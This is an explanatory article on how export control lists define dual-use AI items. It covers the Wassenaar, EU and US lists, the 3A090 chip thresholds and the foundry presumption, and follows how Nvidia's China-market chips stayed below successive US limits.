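# Defining which AI capabilities count as dual-use for export control lists

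## What is a control list, and what makes a definition on it work?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. Most exports need no permission. A control list is the published list of items that do, and an exporter whose product matches an entry must get a licence before shipping it, at least to some destinations. Weapons have their own lists. The lists that matter for artificial intelligence (AI) cover dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools, industrial chemicals and computer chips.

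Since 2022, governments have tried to fit AI into these lists by writing entries for the chips that AI runs on and, for a time in the United States, for trained models. China followed with a draft list in October 2026. Each entry has to be worded so that an exporter can tell whether a product matches it before shipping the product or sending it electronically, and so that a competitor or customs officer with the same product would reach the same answer.

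### The three lists

The widest of the lists belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that in 1996 replaced the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. The WTO counts 42 participating states, and China is not one of them. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a state must, among other things, produce or export arms or sensitive industrial equipment to join, and members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a change. In the founding text (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996), the members promise to control every item on the common lists. The promise is political, and no court can enforce it. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides whom to license. The current lists, on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, date from the members' 2025 plenary meeting.

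The European Union's common control list is Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821. It binds every member state directly, although national authorities issue the licences. Annex I merges the Wassenaar list with those of the separate groups for missile, nuclear, chemical and biological items, and adds a few entries of its own. The US equivalent is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS can add entries that no other government has agreed to, as it did with advanced AI chips in October 2022.

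### Reading an entry: 3A090.a

Each entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and Annex I uses the same basic scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* (2025) explains how to read the code. In 3A090.a, the main entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The A stands for equipment and components. The other letters are B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which in export control means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

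The last three digits normally indicate why the government controls the item, with 000 to 099 indicating national security. This entry's number falls in that range, but the version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. An exporter therefore has to read the entry as well as its number.

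An entry has four parts: a heading, the licence requirements, the licence exceptions and the list of items controlled. The heading of 3A090 is only "Integrated circuits as follows", so the whole definition is in the list of items, which begins with paragraph ".a". A chip falls under that paragraph if its total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's speed, is at least 4800, or if it is at least 1600 and the chip's speed per square millimetre is also high enough.

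Where the chip may go is a separate matter. In February 2025, an item under 3A090.a needed a licence for every destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that requirement in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for the country groups that BIS treats as higher risk, including China, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers that have a US parent company.

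For an exporter the order of work is fixed:

1. Find the entry that describes the item.
2. Note the reasons for control and the column of the Country Chart that belongs to each. The chart is a table with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top.
3. Look up the destination. An "X" in the cell means that the export needs a licence.
4. See whether a licence exception removes the requirement.

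BIS illustrates this with an imaginary item worth $10,000 being shipped to Chad. The item's entry carries national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X in the chart's national security column but not in its anti-terrorism column, so the shipment needs a licence. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000, so the exporter has to check a second exception that the entry allows. For some entries, the exporter skips the chart because the entry itself lists the destinations, as with the regional stability controls on 3A090.

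*The Commerce Control List*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), designates items as EAR99 if they fall under the US rules but match no entry. Most of these items can be exported without a licence. BIS also keeps a series of temporary codes for items that it thinks may deserve control but has not yet permanently classified.

### Duties that do not depend on the list

Under an end-use control, a product on no list may still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with it. In the rule that introduced the chip entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also required a licence for certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China. The bureau therefore had to define a supercomputer, which it did as a machine that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has at least 100 petaflops of computing power at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit (a petaflop is a thousand trillion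 calculations per second). An end-use control still depends on a definition, but of the purpose rather than the product.

Such a control also depends on what the exporter knows. US rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the control by declining to ask. The control on foreign data centres that BIS added in November 2026 uses the same trigger, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can also establish one company's knowledge by sending it an "is informed" letter, a notice that particular exports now need a licence. Similarly, under EU law an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities notify it, or it is itself aware, that the item is meant for weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, for military use.

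Under the US rules, an export does not have to cross a border either. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. A company may therefore need a licence to show a chip's controlled design files to an engineer from China in its Californian office, just as it would to send them to Shanghai. The EU regulation has no such general rule and treats sending technology abroad as the export.

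US export controls generally stop applying to technology or software once someone publishes it without restricting its further distribution, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Encryption source code is a partial exception. The Wassenaar list and Annex I contain similar exclusions for what they call the public domain. Scientists and open-source programmers depend on these exclusions. Because of them, a control on information works only while the holder keeps the information private.

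### The parts of an AI model

That last point matters because the valuable part of an AI model is information. The models in question are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. To train one, a developer gives it a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months, and the total number of arithmetic operations they carry out is called the training compute. Further training then turns the result into a useful assistant or programmer. Running the finished model, called inference, means loading the weights onto chips and calculating an answer, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute. The weights are stored as a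 file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model, or train it a little further for purposes its developer ruled out, without paying for the original training.

A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download its weights, and closed-weight if the developer keeps them on its own servers and sells access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put weights on its list in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but only those of certain advanced closed-weight models. BIS withdrew the entry, 4E091, in November 2026.

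Since Executive Order 14434, US rules have used the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, a name change Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

### Four ways to specify an item

Whoever drafts an entry can describe the thing itself, its purpose, its proven performance, or simply give its name.

An artifact-based definition describes an item by its measurable features. Entry 1C202, on both the US list and Annex I, covers aluminium alloys with an ultimate tensile strength of 460 megapascals or more at 20°C, in the form of tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 millimetres across. Such tubes can be made into rotors for uranium centrifuges. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tubes 81 millimetres wide, and American officials took them for centrifuge parts. Inspectors concluded after the war that they were for artillery rockets. The entry covered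 the tubes whatever their intended use, because they met its measurements.

A function-based definition classifies an item by what its maker designed it to do. US entry 5A980, for example, covers devices "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications and sets no numerical threshold. A tiny microphone inside a working pen plainly qualifies, but a small voice recorder is arguable, and the exporter has to judge the product's design and marketing. Misjudging is serious because items under 5A980 need a licence for every destination.

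A capability-based definition classifies an item by what it can do. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinates controls on missile exports, applies its strictest rules to rockets that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Two rockets built very differently fall under the same rule if they can carry the same load equally far. Engineers can calculate a rocket's range from its design and confirm it in flight, so this kind of definition is much easier to apply to rockets than to products whose abilities are discovered only in use.

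Finally, a list can name the item, as chemical entries do. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas, is on the US list under its own name and its unique registry number, 111-48-8. A licence application for a chemical must also give its registry number, if it has one, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile.

Real entries mix these methods. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a technology distributor's copy of several US entries, includes an entry for chip-making equipment. It covers machines "designed or modified to produce" a layer of material whose thickness varies by less than 2.5 per cent either way, which combines the maker's purpose with a measurable result. It also covers components "specially designed" for such equipment. Even 3A090 refers to purpose, since some of the slower chips are not covered if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

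### Five tests for a definition

Evans (2009) writes in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that export controls between states rest on three assumptions: that governments can know whom to direct controls against, control the transfer of technology, and define the items. The Wassenaar members have published criteria that bear on the second and third assumptions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) included them in its compilation of best practice documents. An item must first be a major or key element in building up military capabilities. The members then consider whether it is available from outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. They also check that no other regime already covers it, mostly to avoid duplication.

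Refusing an export licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same product from a state outside the group that applies the control. The exporter loses a sale, and the buyer still gets the product. This foreign availability can change quickly, so a list entry that is effective one year may not be the next.

How well an export control works depends a good deal on the item's physical form. Customs officers can open a crate, weigh a machine tool and read its serial number. But a file crosses the border in minutes, often between two offices of the same company, and the authorities may not learn of the transfer until much later, if at all.

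A specification is clear and objective if two engineers with the same item would agree on whether the entry covers it. The entries for the aluminium tubes and thiodiglycol easily meet this test. The phrase "primarily useful" is less clear, and companies unsure whether it covers their product will either apply for licences they do not need or ship items they should not.

To these three, two further tests need adding, because a definition can be perfectly clear on the day of publication and fail soon afterwards.

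One test of a definition is whether a maker can design around it by changing the product just enough to fall outside the entry while keeping most of its military value. Numerical thresholds are vulnerable to this because they are clear. India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometres, just under the Missile Technology Control Regime's 300-kilometre threshold, because Russia was a member and India was not. India joined in 2016, and a longer-range version flew the following year. The regime's rules partly address the problem by instructing governments to account for a rocket flying farther with a lighter load. Lists of named chemicals have the same weakness, because a chemist can switch to a closely related molecule. The Soviet nerve agents known as Novichok were missing from the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention until its members added them in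 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisonings. The convention already prohibited them as weapons through a general ban based on purpose, and end-use controls give export authorities the same remedy.

The other test is whether the definition survives technical progress. An entry can fail this test without any evasion, because ordinary products improve until it covers them. American limits on computer exports are the standard example. In 1996, exporting a computer to a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia required a licence if the machine could perform more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000, about 27 times as high, largely because commercially available machines kept exceeding it.

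## How does the US list define an AI chip?

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States raised its computer export limits from 7,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, the unit of a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). CTP added up a machine's operations on numbers of any length but gave less weight to those on shorter, less precise numbers, so a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one. The Wassenaar members agreed to drop CTP in December 2005, and the United States followed in April 2006 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

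The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), gives short numbers no credit at all. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) sets out the calculation:

1. For each processor, take the number of 64-bit operations it can complete in one clock cycle and divide by the length of the cycle. The result is its peak rate, R, in trillions of operations per second.
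2. Multiply R by a weight, W. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other.
3. Add up the results for all the processors that run together and share memory.

The formula is APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ, measured in weighted teraflops. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an R of zero. The EU's 2020 list controlled computers with an APP above 29 weighted teraflops.

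APP suited the supercomputers that worried governments when they adopted it. Simulating a nuclear explosion or the air around a missile takes long chains of calculations in which rounding errors build up, so the numbers must be precise. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better. A model with only 16 or 8 bits per weight can work almost as well, and shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits. AI chip designers therefore fill the silicon with arithmetic units for short numbers.

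Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has both kinds of circuit. According to Nvidia's data sheet it performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 312 trillion 16-bit ones. Its APP and its total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses for AI chips, look like this:

| | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | 64-bit arithmetic only | Whichever bit length gives the highest score |
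| Calculation for the A100 | 9.7 × 0.9 | 312 × 16 |
| Result | 8.7 | 4,992 |
| Threshold | 29 (EU list, 2020) | 4,800 (entry 3A090.a) |

The A100 reaches less than a third of the older limit but exceeds the newer one. Even its APP of 8.7 may be too high, because the EU's definition of a vector processor requires storage slots for rows of at least 64 numbers. If the A100 does not meet that definition, its weight is 0.3 and its APP is 2.9. The choice of weight matters more for a server with eight A100s. If the chips share memory in the way the rule describes, their combined APP is about 70 with the higher weight, which is above the older limit. With the lower weight it is about 23, which is below that limit.

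### Total processing performance

The entry for AI chips, 3A090, rests on two formulas. The Bureau of Industry and Security set them out in full when it reissued the entry in February 2025. The first is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Most of a neural network's computation consists of this step, because the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count the step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. An exporter can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length.

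Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

To calculate a chip's TPP, the exporter uses the theoretical peak speed of all its processing units combined. BIS assumes this peak is the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. If the chip runs at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Makers often advertise the faster speed a chip can reach by skipping multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, but BIS counts the speed without it.

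Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, shows why that last rule matters. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. Without sparsity the speed is half that, about 989.5 trillion. The TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. An exporter who missed the footnote would calculate double the correct TPP. At 64 bits the H100 performs about 34 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of 2,176, but a chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length.

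The second formula is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. The A100's die has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives 6.04.

Only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors count towards the area. Non-planar transistors are the raised, three-dimensional kind that chip makers have used since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Many large processors combine several dies in one package, and some of those dies may come from older, cheaper production lines. If all of them counted, a designer could lower the calculated performance density by adding older dies that contribute little computing power.

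### The thresholds in 3A090 and 4A090

The first two paragraphs of 3A090 cover processors. An entry with four separate tests is easier to follow as a table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

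BIS adopted this structure in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The thresholds were the same in the February 2025 text, and BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule mentions no change to them. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 threshold by 4 per cent and the 5.92 threshold by 2 per cent.

Paragraph .b works as a lower tier. Its licence requirement covers fewer destinations than the one for .a, and exporters of data-centre chips in this tier can use a licence exception. For a sale to China, the exporter must first notify BIS, which can then require a licence.

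A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data. The threshold is more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of package area. The paragraph does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing.

The processor paragraphs leave memory out of the calculation. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, which makes it considerably better at running big models, yet the two chips have the same TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still treat chips within one paragraph differently when it decides on licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send the H200,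 its equivalents and weaker chips to China, but the H200 remains a 3A090.a item.

Entry 4A090 extends the control from chips to the equipment that contains them, and has no thresholds of its own. Paragraph 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting 3A090.a, and 4A090.b covers those that contain a chip meeting 3A090.b. One qualifying chip is enough, so a server is a 4A090.a item whether it has one H100 or eight.

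Some products that contain such chips are listed elsewhere because of another feature. Many servers encrypt data, for instance, and encryption equipment has its own entries in category 5. Until 2023 the rules covered these products with a catch-all phrase about any other listed item that met the performance parameters. BIS replaced the phrase with new paragraphs, whose numbers end in ".z", in nine named entries. An exporter can now look up 5A992.z, for example, without having to work out whether some other entry might apply.

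### Why BIS added density

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered chips that met both a performance threshold of 4,800 and a threshold for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold versions in China with slower links. BIS concluded that chips the entry didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. In 2023 it dropped the link-speed test, as the National Law Review noted, and added a measure of performance density.

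A TPP threshold alone would have been easy to avoid. Large models already train and run on many chips, so a maker could divide a powerful design into smaller chips and sell more of them. Suppose Nvidia made a chip from one quarter of an H100. Its die would measure about 204 square millimetres and its TPP would be about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and four of them would do as much arithmetic as the original. But its density would still be 19.4, because speed and area shrink together, so it would fall under 3A090.a.2.

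A maker that only shrank its chip would have to get the TPP below 1,600 to escape that paragraph. At the H100's density, this means a die of about 82 square millimetres, and a buyer would need ten of them to match one H100, plus the connections between them. Phone processors and other small chips from modern production lines can also be very dense, and without the 1,600 floor the entry would cover a large share of them.

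Alternatively, a maker could keep the die large and make the chip slower. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 on an 800-square-millimetre die has a density just under 5.9, so it falls under .b instead of .a. To avoid .b as well at that speed, it would need a density below 1.6, which takes more than 2,900 square millimetres of modern silicon. The largest die that standard equipment can print in one exposure is 858 square millimetres. The lower tier is less strict for chips with a TPP below 2,400, which are outside 3A090 if their density is under 3.2. Even the fastest of these chips would need a die of only about 750 square millimetres, well within what chip makers can produce.

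Performance density measures how advanced a chip's design and production process are more than how much computing a buyer gets. Two chips with the same TPP do the same arithmetic per second, but the one with the smaller die may need a licence when the other does not.

### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

The entry's numerical criteria are artifact-based, so an engineer could apply them using a chip's data sheet and measured size. Modern gaming cards contain much the same circuits as AI chips, because games now use small neural networks to sharpen images and fill in frames. The numerical criteria alone would have covered many of these cards, but a note to 3A090 excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

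The effect is easiest to see in two Nvidia cards, the L4 for data centres and the RTX 4070 Ti for gamers. Both use the same chip design, with a die of about 295 square millimetres.

| | L4 | RTX 4070 Ti |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 1,940 | about 2,570 |
| Performance density | about 6.6 | about 8.7 |
| Sold for | Data centres | Gaming PCs |
| Under 3A090.a? | Yes | No |

The gaming card is faster and denser, and would fall under 3A090.a.2 on its specifications alone. It is excluded because Nvidia made it for gaming, so the classification depends on the maker's intention, as shown by its engineering choices and advertising.

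The maker has a good deal of influence over that evidence. Nvidia's software licence for its gaming cards, for example, prohibits their use in data centres. This supports the view that Nvidia does not market the cards for that purpose, but it does not stop a buyer abroad from filling a server rack with them. The cards have less memory than a typical AI chip and no fast link to other cards, so they are awkward for training large models but usable for running smaller ones.

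BIS limits the effect of the exclusion by applying it only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but its TPP of about 5,285 makes it a 3A090.a item. The intended use of such chips still matters, because exporters may use a licence exception that involves notifying BIS. The H100 and other data-centre chips in 3A090.a do not qualify for that exception.

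### The foundry presumption

All of this assumes that the exporter knows what the chip can do, but the company that first ships a chip often does not. Most designers of advanced chips have no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, that makes chips for other companies. A packaging company, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), may then mount the finished dies and test them.

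In its January 2025 rule on due diligence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why foundries could not apply 3A090 reliably. A customer might lie about a chip's performance. The contract might forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and performance is hard to work out even with the file. A customer could also order less powerful dies and have a packaging company combine them into a product above the thresholds. Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it had since concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet the thresholds.

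BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or one with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. Without the second presumption, a customer could use the exclusion by describing its chip as a gaming product.

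The foundry or packager had three ways to rebut the presumption:

- **The designer's word.** If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", its data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and density is enough.
- **The foundry's count.** If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
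- **The packager's count.** If a packaging company on a BIS list does the work, it can give the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. A more serious drafting error appears in the paragraph that sums up the presumption, as BIS reissued it in February 2025. It says foundries must presume a chip is controlled if its count is below 30 billion, the reverse of the other paragraphs. Foundries presumably follow the rule as it was evidently intended.

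The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the greatest number of transistors that the production process can fit into a square millimetre. On a process that fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion and passes, whatever its design, while a die of 320 square millimetres counts as 32 billion and fails. Real designs are usually less dense than the maximum, so the foundry may then run standard software on the design file for a closer estimate.

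BIS preferred these measures because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry always knows which process it used, and the foundry and packager can establish the transistor count by sharing information. However, transistor count is a poor way to identify AI chips. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors by Apple's account, while the H100 has 80 billion. The M3 Max avoids the restrictions because Apple is an approved designer and can certify its own products.

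The designer's identity therefore matters a great deal. The initial list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but also Boeing and the payments company Block. Before adding a company, a committee of US agencies weighs its compliance record, its business relationships and its home country's export controls. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can join.

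"Authorized" designers are a temporary category for companies from Taiwan and certain countries, most of them members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. They must have no parent company in an embargoed country and must agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which it reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire on each designer, covering matters such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder or whether someone appears to be overpaying. The category was due to narrow in April 2026 to companies that had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, so unless it extends the deadline again, the category will be empty by mid-2027.

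The presumption applies only to the foundry and the packager. A designer that sells its finished chips classifies them by their actual TPP and density. The same chip can therefore count as a 3A090.a item when the foundry ships it and as uncontrolled when the designer sells it.

### The November 2026 change

The rule of 19 November 2026 introduced a control on remote access to data centres. It also kept the presumption in place and reduced the ways to rebut it. According to Morrison Foerster, whether a foundry can still use a transistor count now depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

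The change matters for South Korea because Samsung runs one of the few advanced foundries, and six of the 24 packaging companies on the BIS list are Korean. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that both transistor-count routes are closed if the designer or its parent is in one of three US country groups that include China and Russia, or in one of the five countries, including Singapore, to which the same rule extended the licence requirement. The presumption can then be rebutted only if the designer itself is approved or authorized. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia that split an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

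Designers can get under a threshold of 30 billion transistors by dividing a design into smaller chips, much as they could with total processing performance (TPP) before BIS added performance density. BIS could have lowered the number, but every reduction would have caught more ordinary chips from every country. Closing the route by nationality avoids this but burdens small designers in the listed countries, who had relied on the transistor count because they had no approved status.

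Until November, a foundry making a 7-nanometre network chip with 10 billion transistors for a company headquartered in Singapore could attest to the transistor count and ship the chip. Singapore is not among the countries whose companies can be authorized, so the designer now has to get onto the approved list, or the foundry has to apply for a licence. Chinese companies cannot join the list, so a foundry making even a small processor designed by a Chinese phone maker has to treat it as a data-centre AI chip and ask BIS for a licence to deliver it.

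## How have chip makers stayed just below the line?

Since 2022 Nvidia has designed chips for Chinese buyers that fall just below American export limits. Each time the government changed what it measured, Nvidia slowed down a different part of the chip.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) covered a chip only if it reached a performance threshold of 4,800 and could link to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met the performance threshold, and its NVLink connections to neighbouring chips carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

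A chip had to fail only one of the tests to avoid the controls, so Nvidia reduced the speed of its links. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The limit applied to traffic over all inputs and outputs except memory, so it also covered the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server. On the H800, that connection adds 128 gigabytes per second, for a total of 528.

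Intel did the same with Gaudi 2, its rival AI chip. The standard version has 24 network ports, which together carry 600 gigabytes per second. The Chinese version had 21, for a total of about 589 gigabytes per second with the server connection included. One more port would have put the chip over the limit.

The entry also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, so a maker could not avoid the controls by slowing a chip's links with a software setting that the buyer might reverse. Nvidia told Reuters in 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

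These chips stayed on the control list under a less restrictive entry, 3A991.p. BIS created it in the same rule for any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations per second. BIS controlled that entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as Iran and North Korea but not to an ordinary commercial buyer in China.

### What DeepSeek did with H800s

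Link speed matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. During training, thousands of chips each work on part of the calculation and then exchange results, so a chip with slow links spends more time waiting. The added wait depends on the software and the rest of the network, and BIS could not measure either in a chip entry.

The best-documented training run on such chips is that of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its technical report, the company said it had used 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to roughly $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Its engineers wrote low-level code that set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. They also gave each server eight fast network cards, which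 made up for some of the missing NVLink capacity. DeepSeek later reported training R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, with 512 H800s.

DeepSeek's V3 matched the leading American models of the time on many benchmarks, so the link limit did not keep a capable laboratory from the frontier. Working around the limit took engineering time and about 15 per cent of each chip's processing units. Nobody outside the company knows what it would have trained with H100s.

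DeepSeek could buy H800s lawfully until October 2023. It is less clear whether it could lawfully put a large number of them in one place, because BIS separately controlled supercomputers in China. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought the machine behind V3 likely breached that control. This is hard to show from DeepSeek's own numbers. Even at the full speed of an H100, the 2,048 chips it reported using would reach about 137 petaflops at 32 bits and 70 at 64 bits, below the limits of 200 and 100. The accusation holds only if the machine had considerably more chips than that.

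### Less arithmetic: the H20 and RTX 4090D

The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 because both chips exceed a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. In a reply to one commenter in the Federal Register, BIS wrongly wrote that it was keeping the link-speed test, but the revised entry has none. The rule was to take effect in mid-November, but within a week of releasing it, BIS told Nvidia to apply the new requirements to its data-centre chips at once.

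Once the entry no longer included link speed, Nvidia could give its next chip for China, the H20, the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100 but with most of its processing power removed, which leaves a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. A TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put it in the lower tier, 3A090.b, so it falls short by 1.3 per cent on TPP and about 9 per cent on density.

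Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for gamers because the ordinary RTX 4090 is too fast for the gaming exclusion. Disabling about a tenth of the processing units brought the TPP down to about 4,707, just under the exclusion's limit. The card's density is still well above 5.92, but that doesn't matter for an excluded chip.

Nvidia's specifications for the data-centre chips, rounded, show what it gave up each time:

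| Chip | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The last column shows why Chinese companies wanted the H20. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read its own memory, is higher than the H100's. Neither version of the entry limited memory bandwidth.

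A model produces text one word-piece, or token, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read practically all of the model's weights from memory, at least if the model has a conventional design. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can produce text for a single user nearly a fifth faster. Each token takes only about 140 billion operations, which the H20 could do more than 2,000 times a second, so the processing units it lacks would mostly have been idle.

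The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them and has more arithmetic to do on each pass. It disappears when the chip processes a long document before answering, or when a developer trains a new model. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes between six and seven H20s. Verdict likewise described the H20 as weaker for training but suitable for inference. Chinese buyers did not use it only for inference. According to the group quoted by Fidelity, Tencent installed H20s in a facility that it used to train a large model.

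### The April 2025 letter

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The government imposed the requirement through an individual notice to the company, and BIS did not change the thresholds in 3A090. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2025) said the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

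The 2023 entry measured neither of the two features in that phrase. The phrase is imprecise because it describes a class of chips by comparison with one product, and "combination" could mean several things. The Financial Times soon reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers that chips would need a licence if they had a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, an input/output bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 for the two. BIS had therefore set thresholds, but exporters learned of them from private notices and the press.

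Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion and H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter, nearly all from before the notice.

By then Nvidia was already designing chips to fit the new limits. In August 2025 Reuters reported that it was preparing a cheaper chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

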